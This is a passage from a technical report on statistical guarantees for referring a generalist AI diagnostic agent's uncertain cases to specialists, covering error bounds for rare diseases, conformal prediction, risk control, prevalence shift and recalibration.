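Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on photographs, with a δ of only 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a classifier could keep about 78% of the images with a guaranteed error rate below 1%. Its error rate on the test images it kept was 0.92%. But they had about 5,000 labelled images for the threshold search, many more than most medical test sets contain.

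The SGR proof adds up the failure chances as if the cutoffs were known in advance, but SGR picks each cutoff after seeing the errors at the previous one. The true chance of failure could therefore be somewhat higher than δ. A developer can avoid this by choosing a grid of cutoffs before seeing any labels and dividing δ by the number of cutoffs in the grid. The limits then hold for all the cutoffs at once, including whichever one the developer picks (*ShiftGuard*, 2026).

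Dividing δ across a long grid makes each cutoff's test harder to pass. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative called fixed sequence testing. The developer orders the cutoffs in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, and tests each with the full δ. The procedure stops at the first cutoff that fails and uses the last one that passed. It doesn't need to divide δ because a false guarantee requires the first unsafe cutoff in the sequence to pass, which has probability at most δ.

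This method's weakness is that the strictest cutoffs can fail without a single error because they keep very few cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% requires at least 59 kept cases with no errors, and showing that it is below 1% requires at least 299. The sequence should therefore start at a cutoff that the developer expects to keep enough cases. Sometimes no starting point works, as in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering*, where none of the tested orders could guarantee an error rate of 0.5%. At 95% confidence, that guarantee would take 598 independent answers without an error, but the pool covered only 492 problems.

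### The cost of rare diseases

A generalist agent can have a low error rate among kept cases and still miss every patient who has a rare disease. Suppose it sees 10,000 patients and keeps 8,000, including all ten who have a bleed around the brain. If it diagnoses all ten with migraine, the error rate among kept cases rises by only 0.125 percentage points. The hospital could then prove that fewer than 1% of kept diagnoses are wrong, even though the agent sends every patient with a bleed home.

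*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* shows the same problem in real data. When a model that classifies images of the digestive tract kept only the 25% of cases with the highest confidence, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from normal images, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal cases it kept.

The hospital therefore needs a separate limit on the share of patients with each dangerous disease whom the agent wrongly keeps. The same equation works, but m is now the number of test patients who have the disease, and k is the number of those the agent wrongly keeps. If k is 0, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = 0.05, and b is about 3/m. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 when a trial has found no cases of a suspected side effect, since finding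 none doesn't prove that the drug never causes it.

To show that the agent misses fewer than 1% of patients with a disease, the hospital needs about 300 patients who have the disease, with no misses among them. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, the hospital must collect about 300,000 visits to find that many. If the agent misses one patient, the hospital needs about 470 patients with the disease, and if it misses two, about 630.

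An agent that only just meets the 1% standard will usually fail this test. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 patients without a miss, and at 0.1% the chance is 74%. A hospital that wants a good agent to pass reliably has to test it on more patients and allow a few misses.

Existing test sets are far too small for this. Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care, an agent that gives a probability for every option at each step of a diagnosis. With a cutoff of 0.70, it kept 269 of the 546 admissions and got 4 wrong, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.4% on the error rate if the cutoff is treated as fixed. None of the four errors involved the diseases in the table below, but the upper limits for those diseases are very high.

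| Disease | Patients in the test | Wrong diagnoses kept | 95% limit on the share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain)** | 7 | 0 | 35% |
| **Meningitis** | 9 | 0 | 28% |
| **Heart attack** | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| **Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung)** | 15 | 0 | 18% |

Decision2Care misdiagnosed four of the seven patients with a bleed, and its confidence was below the cutoff each time. This is how a cutoff should work, but seven patients are too few to rule out an agent that misdiagnoses a third of all bleeds with confidence above the cutoff.

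The overall error rate was also weighted toward common diseases. Nearly half of the kept cases, 130 of 269, were appendicitis, and the agent got all of them right. Among the other 139, the error rate was 2.9%, with a 95% upper limit of about 6.5%. A hospital where appendicitis makes up a smaller share of cases should expect a higher error rate than the overall figure.

Instead of waiting for 300,000 visits, the hospital can collect records of 300 patients already known to have the disease, perhaps from several hospitals, and run the agent on those. Such records are biased because they leave out patients whose disease nobody ever recognised, who may be the hardest to diagnose, and because the notes may reveal the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues excluded admissions whose history disclosed the diagnosis.

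The hospital could also group diseases. If one visit in 50 involves some life-threatening illness, 15,000 visits would provide 300 such patients. But the limit would apply only to the group as a whole, so the agent could still miss most patients with the rarest disease in the group. Setting a separate limit for each disease avoids this but requires more data. For a list of 40 diseases, dividing δ by 40 raises the requirement from about 300 patients per disease to about 665, still assuming no misses.

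### The theorems behind ConfTriage

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, posted August 2026) provides guarantees for a system similar to the referral rule. The system classifies lung nodules, which are small spots on a CT scan, as malignant or benign, and passes uncertain cases from a language model to a specialist image model.

The language model reads a one-sentence description of the nodule's size, location and appearance, such as how sharp its edges are, not the scan itself, and outputs a confidence. Platt scaling turns this into a recalibrated probability of cancer, p̂. The system keeps the case if p̂ is at most 0.22 or at least 0.78, which means a confidence of at least 0.78 in the more likely answer. All other cases go to Certain-Net, an image model trained on nine views of each nodule.

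The first theorem limits the error of the whole system, after the specialist has answered. For n test cases, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ:

> True error ≤ (errors among kept cases + errors among deferred cases) / n + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

The first term is the observed total error, and the second is a safety margin for chance. The theorem assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population of interest and that the threshold is fixed, but it doesn't assume calibration.

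The second theorem compares the system with an ideal version that knows each nodule's true probability of cancer, η, and uses the same threshold and the same specialist:

> Extra error compared with the ideal ≤ 2Δ + π

Here Δ is the average distance between p̂ and η, and π is the chance that the two versions disagree about whether to defer. The proof covers each combination of their decisions. When both versions defer, they get the same answer from the same specialist, so there is no extra error. When both keep the case, the extra chance of error is at most twice the distance between p̂ and η. When only one defers, the extra chance of error is at most 1. The theorem makes almost no assumptions, but Δ can't be calculated directly because nobody can measure η for a single nodule.

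Islam and colleagues argue that, under mild conditions, Δ is at most the expected calibration error (ECE), which they can measure, plus a small correction for the width of the bins. In general, though, the ECE is a lower bound on Δ. It compares averages within a bin, where overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so it can be much smaller than Δ. For example, 55% of the nodules in their data were malignant, so a model that gave every nodule a probability of 0.55 would have an ECE of almost zero. If a perfect reader could tell every malignant nodule from the benign ones, Δ would be about 0.49 and the theorem would allow almost any amount of extra error.

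### What ConfTriage achieved

The test used 955 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest scans, in five groups of 191. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the best of five language models, was right on 83.0% of the nodules alone, and the image model, Certain-Net, was right on 85.1%. Together they were right on 86.9%, with the language model keeping 76.5% of the cases. That is about 125 errors, compared with about 162 for the language model alone and 142 for the image model alone.

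Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.085 to 0.042. It also raised the share of cases kept from 65.5% to 76.5% at the same threshold, and F1 rose slightly, from 0.878 to 0.882. The researchers see this as support for the second theorem, but the support is weak because a different threshold on the raw scores might have raised the share kept similarly.

For the first theorem, they calculated a bound for each group of 191. With δ = 0.05, the safety margin is 8.9 percentage points. The observed error averaged 13.1%, which gives a bound of 21.9%. The worst group had an error of 16.8% and a bound of 25.6%.

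Using Hoeffding's inequality for the safety margin makes these bounds higher than they need to be. The inequality works for many kinds of loss but is loose for simple counts of right and wrong. The Clopper–Pearson limit is lower and needs no further assumptions, although Islam and colleagues call their bound the tightest available without them. The limit is about 18% for the average result of 25 errors in 191 cases. Zhou and Wang found that the choice of method can determine whether a guarantee is possible. With 200 labelled cases and a 10% target, Hoeffding's inequality couldn't certify even a perfect detector after correction for the search, while Clopper–Pearson needed only 73 kept cases without an error.

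In other respects the bounds are too low. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.28 after comparing 51 values on pooled predictions that included every test group, so it wasn't fixed in advance. Correcting for 51 choices would raise the safety margin from 8.9 to 13.5 points and the average bound to 26.6%. The researchers also state that the bounds hold for every group with 95% probability. But each bound has a 5% chance of failing, so the theorem guarantees only a 75% probability that all five hold. Some patients also had several nodules, which are not independent cases.

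### What the combined bound leaves out

The bound counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. The published accuracy and F1 score imply that the system classified about 60 malignant nodules as benign and about 65 benign nodules as malignant. The bound would have been the same if all 125 errors had been missed cancers.

Weighting the errors by harm makes the bound much less precise, because Hoeffding's margin grows with the largest possible loss. If a missed cancer counts as 50 and a false alarm as 1, the average loss is about 3.2 per case, but the margin for a group of 191 cases is 4.4. Bounding the miss rate for malignant nodules separately is more informative. The system missed about 60 of 528, or 11%, and the 95% upper limit is roughly 14%, before any correction for the choice of threshold. Islam and colleagues advise developers to choose a threshold at which the system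 detects at least 95% of cancers, but by this estimate it detects about 89% at their own threshold.

The combined bound also doesn't limit the error among kept cases, because it adds those errors to the specialist's. A system that keeps every case and gets 13% wrong has the same bound as one that refers every case to a specialist that gets 13% wrong. To find out whether the generalist can safely work alone, a hospital has to count the errors among kept cases separately and calculate a limit from that count.

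Finally, the bound depends on how the researchers chose and labelled the nodules. The "true" answers were radiologists' ratings of how malignant a nodule looked, not laboratory results, so the bound limits disagreement with radiologists more than it limits missed cancers. The sentences the language model read also came from radiologists' ratings, so a specialist had already examined each scan before the generalist began. The researchers left out nodules whose median rating was the exact midpoint of the scale. The bound therefore doesn't cover the nodules that radiologists found hardest to judge, which a generalist would most need to refer.

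## Conformal prediction as the trigger for referral

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible diagnoses, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. A referral system can use the size of this set instead of a hand-picked cutoff. The generalist agent keeps the case if the set holds one diagnosis and refers it if the set holds several. The developer chooses the guaranteed frequency, called conformal coverage, and uses labelled cases to set the minimum probability a diagnosis needs to enter the set.

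### Building the set

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which sets aside some labelled cases that played no part in training the model. It has four steps:

1. Run the generalist on n of these calibration cases and have it give a probability to every candidate diagnosis.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability of its true diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
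3. Choose α, the share of sets that may miss the true diagnosis. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a developer has 19 calibration cases. The generalist gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.02 in one case, 0.10 in another and more than 0.10 in the rest, so the two highest scores are 0.98 and 0.90. For 90% coverage, q is the 18th-lowest score (20 × 0.9 = 18), which is 0.90, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.10. For 95% coverage, q is the 19th score, 0.98, and the minimum probability falls to 0.02. The table applies both thresholds to the three invented patients from the start of the report, with some probabilities added.

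| Patient | Probabilities | Set at 90% | Set at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Itchy rash** | Contact dermatitis 0.55, eczema 0.30, ringworm 0.15 | All three | All three |
| **Stiff finger joints** | Rheumatoid arthritis 0.82, osteoarthritis 0.09, psoriatic arthritis 0.09 | Rheumatoid arthritis | All three |
| **Sudden headache** | Migraine 0.88, bleed around the brain 0.06, tension headache 0.06 | Migraine | All three |

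The system keeps the woman with the headache at 90% coverage and refers her at 95%. The patient with stiff joints still needs the referral list at 90%.

If a new patient comes from the same population as the 19 calibration cases, their score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The set contains the true diagnosis when that score falls in the lowest 18 positions, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. This guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, but poor probabilities lead to larger sets and therefore more referrals.

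The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over patients. With 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold covers fewer than 80% of future patients. With 1,000 cases and a 95% target, the actual coverage will usually be between 93.6% and 96.4%.

### ConfAgents

In *ConfAgents*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a referral system they built on this method. A main agent answers a multiple-choice medical question and states its confidence in each option, with the values summing to 1. Software then forms a prediction set with α at 0.05. If the set holds one option, the main agent's answer stands. If it holds more, the main agent recruits a specialist agent for each medical field the options in the set belong to.

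Each specialist breaks the question into smaller ones, looks them up in the Merck Manual (a standard medical reference) and repeats this up to three times if its judgement is still unclear. The main agent reads the specialists' reports and chooses the final answer. The prediction set determines whether any specialists see the case and which ones. A plain cutoff can't do both because it produces only one diagnosis and one number. But if the true diagnosis is missing from the set, the right specialist may not be called.

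Zhao and colleagues tested several versions on MedQA exam questions with the model DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3 alone** | 65.7% | 7 |
| **Referral by a plain confidence cutoff** | 67.8% | 110 |
| **Referral by conformal set (ConfAgents)** | 75.7% | 66 |
| **Specialists discuss every question** | 76.5% | 193 |

ConfAgents scored within a point of discussing every question and took about a third of the time. It also beat the plain confidence cutoff on both score and time, which is harder to explain. Judging by the amount of text the models wrote, the cutoff referred just over half of the questions and ConfAgents about a third. The cutoff gained only two points over the model alone, though referring half of the questions to the specialists at random should have gained five or six.

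Chance could account for much of the gap between ConfAgents and the cutoff. The test subsets had 100 questions each, and the reported standard deviations are 2.9 points for ConfAgents and 4.1 for the cutoff. The description of the experiment also doesn't state the cutoff's value, so a better value might have closed the gap.

How the specialists looked up information mattered at least as much as the trigger. When each specialist could search the manual only once, accuracy fell to 65.5%, no better than the model alone. With GPT-4o, ConfAgents reached 80.2% on MedQA, against 56.8% for the model alone, but adding two worked examples to the single model's prompt raised its accuracy to 72.4%.

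The multiple-choice format makes the method look easier than it would be in a clinic. An exam question supplies a short list that includes the right answer, but in a clinic the generalist agent has to think of the candidate diagnoses itself. If it fails to name the true disease in more than 5% of the calibration cases, those cases all score 1, so q is 1 and a 95% set has to include every disease.

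### Calibrating on similar questions

The standard proof requires the new case to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, so it doesn't apply to ConfAgents. For each new question, the system picks the N most similar questions from its knowledge base and takes the quantile of their scores. The new case therefore determines which cases enter the calibration set, and its score may no longer be equally likely to take each rank among theirs.

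Some methods calibrate on nearby cases and keep a guarantee. *Conformal prediction with localization* (2019) proves one for a corrected method. *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the correction adjusts the quantile level to compensate for giving nearby cases more weight. Zhao and colleagues use the ordinary quantile, without this adjustment. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) gives a weaker guarantee, in which the guaranteed coverage falls by an amount that depends on how much the calibration cases differ from the new one. That amount is hard to estimate, although coverage fell only slightly in the paper's experiments.

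ConfAgents may therefore cover close to 95% of questions in practice, but nobody has proved this, and the published analysis of different α values shows accuracy and time but not coverage. Zhao and colleagues warn that the trigger may be unreliable for cases with no close precedent in the knowledge base.

A dangerous disease that looks like a common one is a particular worry. Suppose the note about the woman with the headache leaves out how quickly the pain came on. The most similar past cases are then ordinary migraines, and in nearly all of them the model gave migraine a probability of at least 0.85. The threshold for her case becomes 0.85, her prediction set contains only migraine, and the generalist keeps her case. A threshold based on a broad mix of cases would probably be lower, because the mix would include diseases that are harder for the model to diagnose.

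### Wrong diagnoses in one-diagnosis sets

The 95% guarantee doesn't limit the error rate to 5% among the cases the generalist keeps. Of 1,000 patients, about 50 may have a true diagnosis outside the prediction set. If the generalist keeps the 500 cases whose sets hold one diagnosis, and all 50 misses are among them, 10% of the kept cases are wrong. The other 500 sets all contain the true diagnosis, so overall coverage is still 95%.

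Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) work out the general formula in *Classification with Reject Option*. They prove it for questions with two possible answers, where a set with both answers can't be wrong and an empty set always is. With more than two, larger sets can also miss the truth, so the formula becomes an upper limit:

> Error rate among one-diagnosis sets ≤ (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-diagnosis sets

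With α at 0.05 and no empty sets, the error rate among the cases the system keeps is at most 5.6% if it keeps 90% of cases, 10% if it keeps half and 50% if it keeps a tenth. The guarantee therefore weakens as the system refers more cases.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. Three language models answered exam questions with up to ten options, and their stated probabilities were averaged to form 95% conformal sets. On 409 health questions, before the models had seen each other's answers, the sets contained the right answer 96.3% of the time. But of the 83 sets that held a single answer, seven (8.4%) were wrong. A referral system would have kept these 83 cases, which made up a fifth of the total but included nearly half of all the misses.

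The same study compared conformal sets with simpler rules. After several rounds of debate, the models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. Conformal sets with more than one answer flagged 81.9% of these errors, along with 31.9% of the questions on which the models agreed and were right. A cutoff of 0.95 on the average probability flagged 79.4% of the errors and 26.8% of the correct agreements. Wang and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction is no better than the simpler rules at catching errors, and that its advantages are the coverage guarantee and the list of alternatives it passes on.

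This is not surprising, because requiring a one-diagnosis set is itself a kind of cutoff, where the leading diagnosis must reach 1 − q and the second must fall short of it. If 1 − q is above 0.5, two diagnoses can never both reach it, so every set holds one diagnosis or none. In the mathematics questions, for example, the threshold for 90% coverage rose to 0.874 by the last round. At that threshold, a system that referred only sets with more than one answer would refer nobody, however unsure the models were. Zhao and colleagues don't specify what ConfAgents does with an empty set. It should refer the case, which makes the rule identical to a plain cutoff of 1 − q.

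A generalist that keeps questioning a patient until only one diagnosis is left also loses the coverage guarantee. Wang and colleagues point out that coverage holds at a round fixed in advance, not at whichever round first produces a single answer. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, 9.0% of the single answers in the first round were wrong, compared with about 19% of those that first appeared in the last two rounds. Cases that take longer to settle are harder, and each extra round gives the prediction set another chance to shrink to the wrong answer.

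Developers can get a guarantee for kept cases by calibrating on kept cases only. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) describes the simplest version, where the rule for keeping a case is fixed beforehand. If the generalist keeps cases when its confidence is at least 0.7 and the diagnosis is unlisted, the developer takes q from labelled cases that pass the same test, and the sets then cover 95% of kept cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extend this to selection rules that depend on the data.

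Some of the kept cases will now have sets with several diagnoses. If the system refers those too, the remaining cases are a new selection, and the 95% guarantee no longer applies to them. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) addresses this by controlling the error rate among the sets a user selects for being informative. A hospital could also count the wrong diagnoses among one-diagnosis sets in a separate test and calculate an upper confidence limit on their error rate, as for any fixed cutoff.

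Developers should be wary of methods that aim for more one-diagnosis sets at the same overall coverage, such as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025). These methods reduce referrals, but up to 50 patients in 1,000 can still have a true diagnosis outside the set, and more of those patients may now stay with the generalist.

### Coverage for each disease

If 20 of 1,000 patients have a bleed around the brain, a system can miss all 20 and still reach 95% coverage, which allows 50 misses. Class-conditional conformal prediction addresses this by giving each disease its own threshold, calculated only from patients who had that disease. On average, the prediction sets then include a bleed for at least 95% of the patients who have one.

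Combined with the referral list, this gives a guarantee for patients who have a listed disease. The system refers anyone whose prediction set contains a listed disease, even if migraine is far more probable. This rule works like the probability limit for each disease described earlier, except that the limit comes from data on past patients instead of estimated costs.

The main obstacle is the number of labelled patients needed. According to *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), a disease with fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so it is included in every prediction set. Each disease therefore needs at least 19 patients for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the system would have to refer everybody.

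Conformal prediction needs only 99 patients, compared with about 300 for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, but its guarantee is weaker. With 99 patients, the threshold is the lowest probability that the generalist gave to a bleed in any of them, and there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate at that threshold is above 1%. The method guarantees only that the miss rate averages 1% or less over many such calibrations.

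Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, group classes with similar scores and calibrate each group together, so that classes with few cases can share data. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this usually came closer to the target coverage for each class than existing methods did. The guarantee then applies to the group as a whole, so the prediction sets can miss one disease in it more often than the others. Classes with too few cases to be grouped use the threshold calculated from all the cases. In medicine, these would be the rarest diseases, which most need a per-disease guarantee.

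Rounded probabilities also cause problems for conformal thresholds. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used these thresholds to screen emails for phishing and spam, and found that GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across all the emails. To keep false alarms on legitimate emails below 1%, the threshold had to move up to the next score, and the share of bad emails caught fell from 88.7% with an ordinary threshold to 56.4%. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%. The problem would be worse for a generalist that rounds small probabilities down to zero. If it gave a bleed a probability of 0 in 6% of the patients who had one, the 95% limit would be 0 and every patient would qualify for referral.

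### Conformal risk control

Coverage treats every miss alike and applies to sets, while a hospital wants to limit missed referrals. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of loss. The developer defines a loss for each case, with a known maximum B, and a setting that makes the system more or less cautious. The method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies:

> (total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

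The expected loss for a new case is then at most α. Adding B assigns the new case the largest possible loss, which compensates for the limited number of calibration cases.

For referral, the developer sets the cutoff τ using, for example, 199 past patients who all needed a specialist. Each patient the rule would have kept is a miss and counts as a loss of 1. With a target of 5%, the condition is (misses + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so the rule may miss at most nine patients. The developer lowers the cutoff from 1 for as long as this condition holds. If the generalist was confidently wrong about many of the 199, the cutoff stays close to 1 and the system keeps few cases. As with coverage, the 5% is an average. For nine misses in 199, a 95% upper confidence limit would be nearly 8%.

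Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Missed referrals meet this requirement because a higher cutoff can only add referrals. The error rate among kept cases can rise, however, because a higher cutoff may remove a larger share of the right diagnoses than of the wrong ones. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly with such losses. The paper proves new guarantees for algorithms whose chosen setting is stable, meaning close to that of a reference algorithm run on the full data, and applies them to image classifiers that answer selectively.

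Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) applied risk control to chest X-rays in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*. Their system, ConfGuide, flags possible findings from a list of 14 and limits the average share of true findings it misses. With the limit set at 10–15%, it flagged an average of 11.6 labels per patient, which gives a doctor almost no useful information. Banerjee and colleagues chose a limit of 45%, partly because the results changed little around that value. At that limit, the system flagged about seven labels per patient and missed 43% of true findings on the test images, which met the guarantee but is a miss rate few hospitals would want.

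ConfGuide's results also show that such a guarantee does not cover later decisions. Nine test patients had a collapsed lung, and the flagged set included it for eight of them. A second model then wrote arguments for and against each flagged finding, and two other models, each simulating a doctor, made separate decisions. Both rejected the collapsed lung in all eight patients. Risk control can limit how many patients a system fails to refer, but a specialist agent can still reject a correct suspicion after referral.

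A low average loss can still include a few very bad outcomes. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) can instead limit the average loss among the worst cases, for example the worst 10%. It also trains the model with the limit in place. In the paper's tumour-image experiments, capping the share of missed tumour only after training could cause many false alarms, and training with the cap reduced them.

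### What no method can promise each patient

A patient wants to know whether the prediction set is reliable for people like them, not for the average patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain the difference in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients might be wrong about every patient under 25, if the predictions for older patients are accurate enough to compensate.

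Without assumptions about the population, a method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual only if its predictions are too vague to use. For a numerical prediction, such as a change in blood pressure, the range would have to be infinitely wide on average. For a diagnosis, the set would have to list practically every disease. When patients' details vary continuously, no past patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that people with this exact combination of age, history and symptoms differ from even the most similar past patients.

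One compromise would be to guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to do this is to require 99.5% coverage overall, which allows five misses in 1,000 patients. Even if all five fell in one group of 100, that group's coverage would be 95%. The sets would be much larger, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can protect all such groups and do essentially better.

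Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for a limited collection of groups named in advance. A hospital can calibrate separately for patients under 25 or for people with a sudden headache, if it has enough labelled cases in each group. The woman with the headache would then have a guarantee that holds on average across patients with sudden headaches, but not for her individually. Barber and colleagues also give a method that covers groups of similar patients, and show that its prediction sets must grow as the collection of groups becomes more complicated. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) is part of a large body of later work on useful guarantees that fall between coverage for the average patient and coverage for each individual.

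### When new patients differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees rest on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Roughly, the new case must resemble the old ones and go through the same system. A city hospital's calibration cases may not be exchangeable with patients at a rural clinic, or with the hospital's own patients during a flu epidemic.

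Changes to the software break exchangeability even if the patients stay the same. Suppose the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.10, and a new prompt makes the model give its top diagnosis 0.95 where it used to give 0.80. Second diagnoses now rarely reach 0.10, so most sets shrink to one diagnosis and the system refers far fewer patients, although it is no more accurate. An update to the model can have the same effect, and a vendor that hosts the model may update it without involving the hospital.

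A small change in the population can raise the error rate only slightly. Bista and colleagues state that their email filter's error rate can exceed its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new populations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. With a target of 5% and a distance of 0.03, up to 8% of prediction sets could miss the true diagnosis. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a similar result that compares cumulative distributions. A hospital can't measure either distance without knowing the true diagnoses of new patients, and once it has enough of those, it can recalibrate instead.

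### An audit under changed prevalence

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) examined what happens to individual patients when a disease becomes less common. It used conventional prediction models, not language models, to estimate whether people with lung cancer would die within 24 months. In that time, 59.8% of the 420 patients in the training group died, compared with 22.8% (28 of 123) in the new group.

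The system formed 90% sets from the two possible outcomes. It released a patient without human review only if the set contained survival alone, and sent everyone else to a person. Li and colleagues split the new group at random 200 times. Each time, they used one part to correct for the lower death rate, another to calibrate the threshold and the rest to test the decisions. These are the average results for the model based on clinical data:

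| Method | Patients sent to review | Patients who died that the system had released |
|---|---|---|
| **One threshold, no correction** | 100% | 0% |
| **One threshold, corrected for prevalence** | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| **Separate threshold for each outcome** | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction more than halved the reviewers' work, and conformal coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die, and a hospital that tracked only workload and coverage would have called the correction a success. The system released these patients because the correction had lowered everyone's estimated risk and the single threshold depended mostly on survivors, who made up three-quarters of the calibration cases.

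Li and colleagues derive how little the overall guarantee protects a minority. If a share π of patients have the condition, coverage of 1 − α ensures only that the sets include it for at least this share of them:

> 1 − α/π

If a disease affects 22.8% of patients (π = 0.228), 90% marginal coverage (α = 0.10) guarantees that the prediction set will include the correct diagnosis for at least 56% of the patients who have it. If the disease affects 5% of patients or fewer, the guaranteed minimum is zero, even with 95% marginal coverage.

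Separate thresholds prevented most of the dangerous releases, but mainly by releasing hardly anyone. At 90% coverage, the method needs at least nine calibration patients who died, but the average split had seven. 77% of splits had too few, and in those splits the system could release nobody. Even when the calibration set was about twice as large, at 61 patients, the system sent 85% to review.

The audit was small, with 28 deaths reused in every split, and it concerned survival, not diagnosis. Both before and after the correction, a second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the patients who died. So the correction isn't always the cause of these releases, but the coverage figure was misleading for both models.

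Even if a referral rule's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it misses more patients when the disease becomes more common. Suppose a system refers 95% of patients who have a dangerous disease. At 2% prevalence, 20 in every 1,000 patients have the disease and the system misses one. At 10%, 100 have it and the system misses five. If the system also refers 40% of patients without the disease, the chance that an unreferred patient has it rises from about 1 in 590 to 1 in 109. To miss no more than one per 1,000 patients at the higher prevalence, a hospital would have to raise the sensitivity to 99%.

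### Monitoring and recalibration

A hospital can monitor some warning signs without confirmed diagnoses. Each week it can track how many sets hold one diagnosis, how many are empty, how often each disease appears and how the confidence scores are spread. A sudden rise in one-diagnosis sets after a software update is a reason to stop and check. However, these figures can stay steady while accuracy falls. Bista and colleagues stress that monitoring can warn of a shift but doesn't restore the guarantee.

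To check coverage itself, the hospital needs true diagnoses, which it can get from the random audit of kept cases and a similar sample of referred cases. If coverage is 95%, about ten of 200 random cases should have sets that omit the true diagnosis. An alarm set at 16 misses would go off less than 5% of the time if coverage were still 95%, and about 86% of the time if it had fallen to 90%. Based on the audit in the lung cancer study, the hospital could also count the patients with a listed disease whom the system kept. That number will be too small to detect anything but a large change, so the hospital should investigate each of these cases.

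Cases from ordinary follow-up are a poor substitute for a random sample. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed cases reach the calibration set by different routes, such as automatic clearance or an analyst's review, and each route over-represents certain kinds of case.

After any change to the model or prompt, the developer has to freeze the new version, run it on fresh labelled cases and then recalculate the threshold before putting it into use. Old transcripts are not enough for an agent that interviews patients, because the new version may ask different questions. The developer could rerun the interviews with simulated patients built from hospital records, as in the Dresden study, and then check the threshold on real patients.

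Automatic corrections for a change in prevalence need the same testing. Li and colleagues tried a conformal method that assumes only the frequency of the outcome has changed, and patients with the same outcome look the same as before. With the scan-based model, it sent 8% of patients to review and released 84.5% of those who died. Until a hospital has enough new cases to calculate a reliable threshold, it is safer to refer more patients than usual, starting with everyone whose set contains a listed disease.
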